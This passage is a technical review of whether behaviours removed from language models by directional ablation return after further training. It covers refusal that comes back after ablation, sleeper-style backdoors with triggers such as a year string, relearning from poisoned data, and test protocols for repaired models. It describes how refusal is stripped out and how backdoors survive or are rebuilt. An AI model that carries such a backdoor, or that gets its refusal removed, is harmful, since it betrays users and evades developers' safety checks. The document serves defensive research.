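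The measurements also cover only the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. Training might have changed how other weights detect harmful requests or read the residual stream. Projecting repair updates away from d therefore doesn't guarantee that the ablated behaviour stays removed.

### Whether self-repair explains the return

Glass and colleagues did not trace how refusal came back, but they suggest that training may have rerouted it through circuits the models already had. Refusal can also span several directions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B complied with more than half of harmful requests only after at least three directions were ablated.

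The idea that a model already contains alternatives has some support from research on self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate, without further training, when an earlier part is disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

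Disabling a layer led to two kinds of compensation. A later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss in the answer's score.

More recent work suggests that the compensating parts are active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the judgement. They then changed the strength of that signal, λ, from its normal value of 1, through 0 (no signal), to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). For most of the later components they examined, the contribution to the correct answer followed a straight line:

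contribution = c + γλ

Suppose c is 0.5 and γ is −1. With the signal at full strength, the component contributes −0.5, which counts against the correct answer. With the signal removed, it contributes +0.5. Its response to the signal is the same throughout, although it may appear to have started compensating for the removal. Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes in 68 of 81 components, 52 of them negative. The lines they fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well.

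Layers also counteract one another even when none has been disabled. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of adjacent layers on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, the outputs had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, meaning each layer partly cancelled the one before. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match.

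Deleting part of a layer's output can therefore also stop later layers from counteracting that output. But this self-repair happens as soon as the model runs. The 6% average refusal rate that Glass and colleagues measured straight after ablation already included any self-repair, so self-repair alone can't explain the rise to 61% after training.

Self-repair could still have made refusal easier to restore through training. If some components already push weakly towards refusal, a small change might be enough to strengthen them. In a fully ablated model, they would have to act through directions other than d. This remains a guess, because none of the three self-repair studies tested refusal or trained a model after disabling part of it.

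### How models relearn what an edit removed

Experiments that retrain a model after removing a concept more closely resemble a repair. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) started with small models trained to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

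In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, pruning reduced the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, but the concept had moved from the last layer, which had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names before pruning, to a middle layer.

The neurons that took over tended to be ones that already responded to related words. One that had responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also came to respond to "Damascus". Refusal could plausibly return in the same way, with training recruiting components that already do something similar. Lo and colleagues caution that a neuron's old and new roles were only loosely related.

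The experiment is a limited guide to repair because its retraining data directly rewarded the removed skill, which clean repair data would not do. The ranking also didn't always find the neurons that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, removing the chosen neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random halved it.

A removed ability can also return when the fine-tuning data contains no examples of it. Researchers call this benign relearning and have mostly studied it in unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recovered forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data, and attributes this to similar sentence structure in the forgotten content and the new data. If the same applies to ablation, examples that resemble the removed responses only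 in form could help bring the behaviour back.

Ordinary testing may not reveal that a removed behaviour can return under fine-tuning. In experiments reported in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), training the model's weights brought forgotten knowledge back, but rephrasing the questions, adding a jailbreak prefix or showing the model five examples of the forgotten material did not.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back unlearned behaviour. It argues that unlearning can make the target answers less likely while leaving intact much of the structure that produced them, which later training can then reactivate. The theory probably doesn't extend to directional ablation, because it covers unlearning that trains a model's output probabilities and explicitly excludes methods that intervene on internal representations.

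In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks with only two layers, so they could inspect the weights directly. The networks learned to recognise several logical clauses, each a group of inputs that must all be true. The researchers erased one clause, trained the network on the others for up to 60 passes, and counted how often it again recognised at least 80% of examples of the erased clause.

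The result depended on the method of erasure. Gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the clause, failed to keep it erased in 46% of runs. The failure rate was 83% for subtracting the weight changes produced by training on the clause. Both methods left the weights close to their original values. Training a new network on the old one's answers, with the clause left out, produced very different weights, and the clause never returned after training on the other clauses.

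Directional ablation, like the first two methods, leaves most of the original weights intact, so relapse is a concern even with perfectly clean data. But the weights seem to change differently during retraining. In the small networks, nearly all of the weight change during recovery lay along the line of the original erasure, whereas training barely moved the ablated language models' weights back along the edit.

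The size of the networks might explain this. A two-layer network may have few ways to recognise a clause besides the one it first learned, while a language model with dozens of layers has many components that could support refusal. The measurements also differ. Kodama and colleagues compared changes in only the few weights that belong to one clause, whereas Glass and colleagues compared patterns across thousands of inputs. Chance alignment is much higher with so few weights, but not high enough to explain values close to 1.

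### Whether LoRA or frozen layers would prevent it

Glass and colleagues expect LoRA to disturb the edited weights less than full-parameter training does, but refusal may return even if they are right. It returned after full-parameter training, which left those weights almost intact.

Studies of knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model, suggest that LoRA does not reliably preserve earlier changes better than full-parameter training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. On average, full-parameter training reduced the success rate of the edits by 38% and LoRA by just under 30%, but which one reduced it more depended on the model. The table shows two cases that both used the editing method MEMIT.

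| Model and number of edited facts | Success before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full-parameter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 facts | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |

Freezing the edited layers is another precaution, but the evidence on it conflicts. Wen (2025) found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that freezing the layers associated with an edit helped the model keep it. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer. Their result is more consistent with the return of refusal, because in both cases changes elsewhere in the model could apparently undo an edit.

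Wen also found that fine-tuning erased edited facts much more easily than facts the model had learned in pretraining. Refusal was part of the original models and the ablation came later, so the ablation might likewise be more fragile than the refusal. It is unclear how far this comparison holds, though, because knowledge edits add a specific answer, while ablation removes a component of the weights.

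### Experiments that could identify the route

The simplest test is to ablate the same direction, d, again after training. Refusal still depends on d if it disappears, and has moved to other directions if it remains. Glass and colleagues expect it to remain but did not run the test. A developer could then find a new refusal direction from the trained model's activations, compare it with d, and check whether ablating the new direction removes refusal.

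A developer could also test whether the behaviour's return depends on changes to the edited matrices by resetting them to their values just after ablation and keeping the other fine-tuned weights. If the model still refuses, changes to the other weights are enough to bring refusal back, and constraining only the edited matrices would not have prevented it.

The effect of the training data needs a separate experiment, and Glass and colleagues propose varying the share of refusals in the SFT data. For repair, the most informative version would include a run with no refusals and the same training on an unedited model. If refusal returned in the ablated model even without refusals in the data, filtering the data would not be enough to prevent it. If refusal returned only as the number of refusals grew, a developer would have good reason to search repair data for even a few hundred examples of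 the removed behaviour.

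## Whether a removed backdoor returns, and how to test a repaired model

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether backdoors removed with NEEDLE stay removed after further training. The nearest evidence so far comes from other ways of removing backdoors, mostly in models that process images, and from the return of refusal that Glass and colleagues measured.

A removed backdoor could return while the developer repairs the model by training it on clean data, or later if someone trains it on new poisoned examples. The model could also ignore the original trigger but respond to an altered one. A model may resist one of these and not the others, so each needs its own test.

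### Clean repair after other kinds of edit

Some defences already combine an edit with training on clean data. BD-VAX, a baseline that Kim and colleagues tested, suppresses the most suspicious 35% of MLP channels, then repairs the model on 200 clean Alpaca examples. The attack success rate (ASR) started at nearly 100% in every model, and the table gives the rate after the repair.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
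|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadNet | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| Insult | Sleeper | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Refusal | BadNet | 96.5% | 54.5% |
| Refusal | Sleeper | 71.5% | 3.0% |
| Code | BadNet | 29.5% | 74.0% |
| Code | Sleeper | 12.5% | 33.0% |

The repair raised average benchmark performance above the backdoored model's by 1.64% on Gemma and 3.89% on Qwen, the largest gains of any defence in the comparison, but many of the backdoors still worked. In the Qwen model with the code backdoor and the BadNet trigger, the average score rose from 69.46 to 69.99, so the repair would have looked successful on capability alone. However, 74% of triggered coding requests still produced the secret key.

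*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports equally mixed results for models that answer questions about images. One of its baselines, Fine-Pruning, deletes the neurons that are least active on clean data and then trains the model on 1,000 clean examples. Across 24 combinations of model, task and attack, the final ASR ranged from 0% to 99.8%.

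Neither paper reports the attack success rate after the edit but before the repair training. A final rate of 74% could therefore mean that the edit failed or that the repair undid it. Measuring the rate at that point would distinguish the two.

### Why a backdoor might return less than refusal

The results on refusal are only indirect evidence about backdoors, and they could support either conclusion. Glass and colleagues suspect that refusal returned because their training data contained about 260 written refusals. For most backdoors, clean repair data contains no comparable examples. For instance, no example trains the model to insert a secret key into a program, and each example of ordinary code slightly favours leaving it out.

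A backdoor is also a narrower behaviour than refusal, so training may have fewer ways to restore it. Kim and colleagues planted each of their main insult backdoors with only 500 poisoned examples. In a further test, they planted the backdoor by training all the weights instead of an adapter, which could have spread it more widely. Removing one direction per layer still cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen.

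When Kim and colleagues applied clean training to models they had not ablated, it had little effect on the refusal and code backdoors. This suggests that clean training barely changes the parts of the model that handle the trigger. If so, it may also do little to rebuild those parts after an ablation. But the attack success rate in these models was already close to 100%, so the experiment could not have shown whether clean training strengthens a weakened backdoor.

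### Why it might return anyway

Parts of the backdoor can survive the edit. After NEEDLE, for example, the trigger still produced a signal in Gemma's refusal subspace. Repair training could strengthen later weights that respond to this signal, as in the two-dimensional example.

A backdoor may also depend on abilities that the repair is meant to strengthen. Yang and colleagues took the weight changes from backdoor training and kept only the directions that seemed specific to the backdoor. The attack success rate was then low, so the backdoor evidently also needed the directions the model had learned for its ordinary task. In a language model, the code backdoor similarly relies on the ability to write programs. Repairing that ability might help an incompletely removed backdoor work again.

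The risk seems highest when the target response is a refusal, because the examples that keep the model safe resemble it. NEEDLE also protects the refusal subspace, so the model can still refuse.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate these backdoors from ordinary refusal by giving the model the same ordinary answer after each prompt, with and without the trigger, and comparing the activations. Comparing triggered refusals with ordinary answers would have produced a direction that mostly represented refusing. Their direction still overlapped heavily with the refusal subspace, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen.

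The edit was also less complete on Qwen. It left an ASR of 11.5% for one refusal backdoor and 15.5% for the other, compared with accidental trigger rates (ATR) of 1.5% and 0.5%. A repair would therefore start with a backdoor that still partly worked, and the repair data would reinforce responses much like the backdoor's target. These are the backdoors in Kim and colleagues' study to which the evidence on refusal most plausibly applies.

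### Relearning from new poisoned examples

A developer can screen their own repair data but can't control what others do with a released model. Researchers therefore test some cleaned models by training them on a few poisoned examples. Any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data, so the test needs to compare the cleaned model with one that never had a backdoor. If the cleaned model learns the backdoor faster, the removal was probably incomplete.

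Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, compared how quickly a repaired image classifier relearns a backdoor with how quickly a clean one learns it. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of one backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%. When they then trained the repaired model on 10% poisoned data, the ASR reached 93.5% within two passes through the data. A model that had never had the backdoor needed seven passes to reach a similar level.

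Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran a broader test with far fewer poisoned images. They planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, removed them with several published methods, and then trained each cleaned model for five passes over 1,000 images. These included some images with the trigger, but less than 1% as many as were used to plant the backdoor. For a model trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset with 5% of its 50,000 images poisoned, that is fewer than 25.

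All the published methods tested lowered the attack success rate (ASR), but it rose quickly again after further training that included a few poisoned images. For two of the best methods, it returned to an average of about 82% and 85%. Models that had never been backdoored kept a low ASR after the same training, so the poisoned images were not enough to teach a backdoor from scratch.

The models that resisted had been trained on images that contain the real trigger but have the correct labels, a method Min and colleagues call exact purification. In the four sets of CIFAR-10 experiments, their average ASR after the poisoned training was 2.2% to 3.3%. Min and colleagues consider exact purification impractical because a defender rarely knows the trigger. Someone using NEEDLE does know it, so they could use the closest equivalent for a language model, Overwrite SFT with prompts that meet all the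 backdoor's conditions.

### How far the model has moved from the backdoor

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model away from its backdoored state. They mixed the weights of the backdoored and cleaned models in different proportions and measured the attack success rate of each mixture. With the published methods, the rate rose above 20% once the mixture was more than half backdoored. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored share passed about 80%.

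For directional ablation, this mixture takes a simple form. If W is an original matrix, W′ is the ablated one, and t is the ablated model's share, the mixture is

(1 − t)W + tW′ = W − t · d dᵀW

Mixing in the backdoored model therefore has the same effect as weakening the ablation. In the two-dimensional example, the later layer's reading for the trigger is 8 − 6t. It rises from 2 in the fully ablated model to 5 in an equal mixture.

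This suggests a test of a repaired model that needs no poisoned training. Let U be the change that repair training made to the matrix. The developer keeps U and restores part of the ablated component, using

W + U − t · d dᵀW

and then lowers t from 1 in small steps. If the backdoor reappears when t is still 0.9, the removal is fragile. If it reappears only when t is close to 0, there is more of a margin. But even a wide margin would not rule out relapse, because refusal returned in Glass and colleagues' models with the edit almost intact. This test is a derivation from Min and colleagues' work, and none of the papers here tries it on a language model.

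Min and colleagues' remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, also uses this path. At each training step, it moves temporarily from the current weights W_c towards the backdoored weights W₀, to the point

W̃ = W_c + ρ · (W₀ − W_c) / ‖W₀ − W_c‖

where ρ sets the distance. It calculates the gradient there but applies it to W_c. The training data includes clean images and images with an estimated trigger, all correctly labelled. The backdoor is stronger at W̃, so the gradient can correct behaviour that would hardly appear at W_c.

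With this method, the average attack success rate after poisoned training ranged from 0.95% to 7.48% across six combinations of dataset, model and poisoning rate. Min and colleagues write that it was below 4.5%, but four of the six averages in their tables are higher. Accuracy also fell, from 94.6% to 92.7% in one CIFAR-10 model and from 73.1% to 68.2% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet. They leave language models to future work.

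### A projection that resisted re-poisoning

Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, is more similar to directional ablation because it removes directions from a model's weights with a single projection. It requires the public weights from before the backdoor training. The defender trains a copy of these weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples, then compares the resulting weight changes with the suspect model's. Any major direction in the suspect model's changes that lies more than 50° from the clean directions counts as part of the backdoor.

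If ΔW = W − W_pre is the change in the suspect model and the perpendicular, unit-length columns of D are the backdoor directions, the edit is

W* = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

Here D is on the right, so the edit changes how the matrix responds to certain inputs. Directional ablation multiplies on the left and changes which outputs the matrix can write. Since DᵀD is the identity,

W*D = WD − ΔW D = W_pre D

The matrix therefore responds to inputs along the backdoor directions exactly as it did before the backdoor training.

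If backdoor training had changed only the trigger's column in the example matrix W = [[3, 1], [2, 4]], so that W_pre was [[0, 1], [1, 4]], OrthoPurify would use D = (1, 0)ᵀ and restore W_pre. The later layer's reading for the trigger would fall from 8 to 1. Its reading for arithmetic would stay at 6, whereas directional ablation reduced it to 4. Real backdoor training also changes how the model handles ordinary inputs, so the backdoor's changes are harder to separate from the rest. In one case, OrthoPurify lowered a model's score on questions about images from 70.2% to 61.4%.

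OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 main experiments. Yang and colleagues then tested whether two of the backdoors would return in LLaVA-1.5-7B by training repaired models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. The ASR rose substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify than after two pruning defences, where as few as 50 examples restored a high ASR.

CLP, one of the pruning defences, is a poor comparison because it had left an ASR of 59.8% for one backdoor and 50.6% for the other, so those models had much less to relearn. Fine-Pruning is a fairer comparison because it had reduced the rates to 0.6% and 3.7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but they did not test a model that had never been backdoored. Their results show that models relearned the backdoor more slowly after OrthoPurify than after pruning, but do not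 show that OrthoPurify had removed it completely.

It is unclear whether directional ablation would do as well, because it does not restore the matrix's earlier response to the trigger. If Min and colleagues are right, an edit as small as NEEDLE's might also leave the model close to its backdoored state. For both reasons, the model could relearn the backdoor quickly, but only a direct test would show whether it does.

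### Altered triggers

A backdoor that no longer responds to its original trigger may respond to a slightly different input. Min and colleagues trained a small network to make slight changes to images that already contained the trigger. These changes raised the attack success rate (ASR) on cleaned image classifiers by about 66 percentage points on average, without changing the classifiers' weights. The same kind of change had little effect on clean images or on models that had never been backdoored. Changes designed for one defence also worked to some extent against others, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

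Language models need a different test, because people can reword a text trigger in many ways. Kim and colleagues used the same trigger to find the backdoor direction and to test whether NEEDLE had removed it. They did not test, for example, whether a model with the trigger "Current year: 2027." also responds to another year or to the same year in different words. An edit based on one wording could miss part of the model's response to another.

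The developer should therefore reserve some variants of the trigger for testing, for example with different wording, capitalisation, punctuation or positions in the prompt. They should also test these variants on the original backdoored model, because a rate of zero after repair is evidence of success only if the variant worked before. If a variant produces the target in 80% of the original model's responses and in none of the repaired model's, the removal extends to that variant. A variant that works only after the repair would be an especially clear warning.

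### Four models to compare

Testing the repair requires four versions of the model: the original backdoored model, the ablated model, the ablated model after repair training, and the original model after the same training. The table uses invented results for a code backdoor to show what each version adds to the test.

| Model | GSM8K | ASR | ATR | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 99% | 0% | 23% |
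| Ablated | 68% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Ablated and repaired | 74% | 6% | 0% | 25% |
| Original, same training | 76% | 97% | 0% | 26% |

The repair recovered 6 of the 7 points lost on GSM8K, but it also started to restore the backdoor, raising the ASR from 0% to 6%. Without the ablated model's 0% result, the developer could not tell whether the backdoor had started to return or the ablation had missed part of it. Training the original model on the repair data did little to remove the backdoor, so the ablation must account for most of the remaining suppression.

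For other backdoors, comparison with the trained original could change the conclusion. For example, clean SFT alone removed the Sleeper insult backdoor from Gemma. If an ablated copy also finished with an ASR of 0%, the result would suggest that the ablation was unnecessary and would not show that it had lasted.

Both trained models need all four measurements at each checkpoint, including one before the first update. For the code backdoor, the ASR test needs to use requests for code, since triggered questions about history would give an ASR of zero even if the backdoor worked perfectly.

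If a model refuses more often after a repair, it could be safer, or a refusal backdoor could be returning. Kim and colleagues note that these backdoors can themselves suppress harmful responses. Before any defence, the harmful-response rate was between 1.2% and 6.8% in the four models with refusal backdoors, compared with at least 23% in the others. Overwrite SFT removed the refusal backdoors and raised the rate to between 18.7% and 23.4%, while Clean SFT left them working and raised it only to between 3.5% and 14.6%. The ASR on harmless triggered requests would help show whether a backdoor has returned.

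### How many triggered prompts to use

A test can measure an ASR of zero even when the true rate is higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no hits in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. Kim and colleagues found no hits in 200 prompts for each code backdoor after NEEDLE, so the true rates could be as high as about 1.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 600 prompts.

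The table gives the upper limits for small numbers of hits.

| Hits | 200 prompts | 600 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 1.3% |

These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. If a developer divides 600 prompts equally among 20 variants of the trigger, each variant gets only 30. With no hits, the upper limit on the average rate is 0.5%, but the rate for any one variant could still be almost 10%. The developer should use more prompts for the variants that worked best in the original model.

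Choosing among checkpoints can also make a result look better than it is. If the true ASR is 1%, a test with 200 prompts has a 13% chance of finding no hits. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one finds no hits is about 76%. The risk is lower when the tests share prompts, but the developer should still confirm the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

As with benchmark questions, using the same prompts before and after repair makes it easier to detect a small rise in ASR. Suppose that, of 600 prompts, six produce the target only after repair and none produces it only before. If repair had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The six changes are therefore reasonable evidence of relapse, although the ASR has risen by only 1 percentage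 point.

How much a single match matters depends on the scoring rule. The code backdoor's target is a long, fixed line that a model is very unlikely to write by chance, so even one match is worth investigating. For the refusal backdoors, a few keyword matches may occur without the backdoor.

Counting hits can also miss the early stages of a relapse. Kim and colleagues generated one response per prompt by choosing the most probable token at each step. A target can become much more probable without ever becoming the top choice. For a fixed response such as the insult, the developer can calculate

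s = log p(target | prompt with trigger) − log p(target | prompt without trigger)

and average it over the prompts. If the probability of the target after the trigger rises from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, and its probability without the trigger stays the same, s increases by 11.5. The ASR would still be zero. A steady increase in s during repair would be an early reason to examine the data or stop, though no experiment covered here has established what size of increase predicts relapse.

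### When to stop, edit again or discard the repair

The results suggest different actions:

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The skill recovers and the ASR stays level with the ATR | The ablation has held for the tested triggers | Stop training and confirm on new prompts |
| The ASR rises above the ATR partway through | Training is restoring the backdoor | Return to the last checkpoint before the rise |
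| The ASR has risen, but removing d again stops it | The backdoor is using the old direction | Ablate d again and retest the skill |
| The ASR has risen, and removing d again does not stop it | The backdoor is using other directions | Estimate a new direction from the repaired model |
| The ASR and ATR rise together | The target has spread to ordinary prompts, or the scoring rule is counting innocent answers | Read the responses and search the repair data |
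| Only altered triggers work | The edit was too specific to one wording | Estimate the direction again from several variants |

If the backdoor returns during repair, the simplest response is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the model had already recovered the damaged skill at that checkpoint, the repair can end there. If it had not, continuing with the same data would probably restore the backdoor again. The developer should then search the data for examples that resemble the target response, or add triggered prompts with clean answers, and restart from the ablated model.

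Estimating and ablating a new direction is riskier, because another ablation can damage the skill that the repair has just restored, so it helps to decide in advance how many rounds to allow. If a second ablation removes the backdoor but causes a similar loss of skill, and a second repair brings the backdoor back, the backdoor and the skill probably share too much of the model's internal computation for this approach to separate them. The developer should then discard the repair and choose between the weaker ablated model and another method of removal.

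A repair that passes the backdoor tests may still be worth discarding if the harmful-response rate rises. If the rate rises by a similar amount in the original model after the same training, the training data is probably the cause, and adding suitable refusals to it may help. If the rate rises only in the ablated model, the edit may have made refusal more fragile, and it would make more sense to start again from a version that protects refusal better.

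### Testing for fast relearning

The developer runs the re-poisoning test last, on a copy of the repaired model, and then deletes the copy. The test needs a comparison model that has never had the backdoor but has received the same repair training. The best choice is the public model the attacker started from. Kim and colleagues assume that a defender has no access to that model. In that case, another model of the same family and size can be used, but it is a weaker substitute.

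The amount of poisoned data determines what the test can show. Sha and colleagues used enough that even the clean model learned the backdoor, so the two models differed only in how quickly they learned it. Min and colleagues used so little that the clean models barely learned it. Testing several amounts, with the same training for both models, avoids relying on one that may be too large or too small. The models can then be compared by how much poisoned data each needs to reach a given ASR, such as 50%, averaged over several runs.

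If the repaired model needs about as much training to learn the backdoor as the comparison model does, there is no sign that the old backdoor makes relearning easier. If it needs much less, some of the backdoor has probably survived, even if the ASR was zero before the test. A company that keeps the model private and screens all later training data might accept that risk. But strangers will train an open-weight model on data the developer never sees, so fast relearning is a good reason to try a more thorough removal before release.
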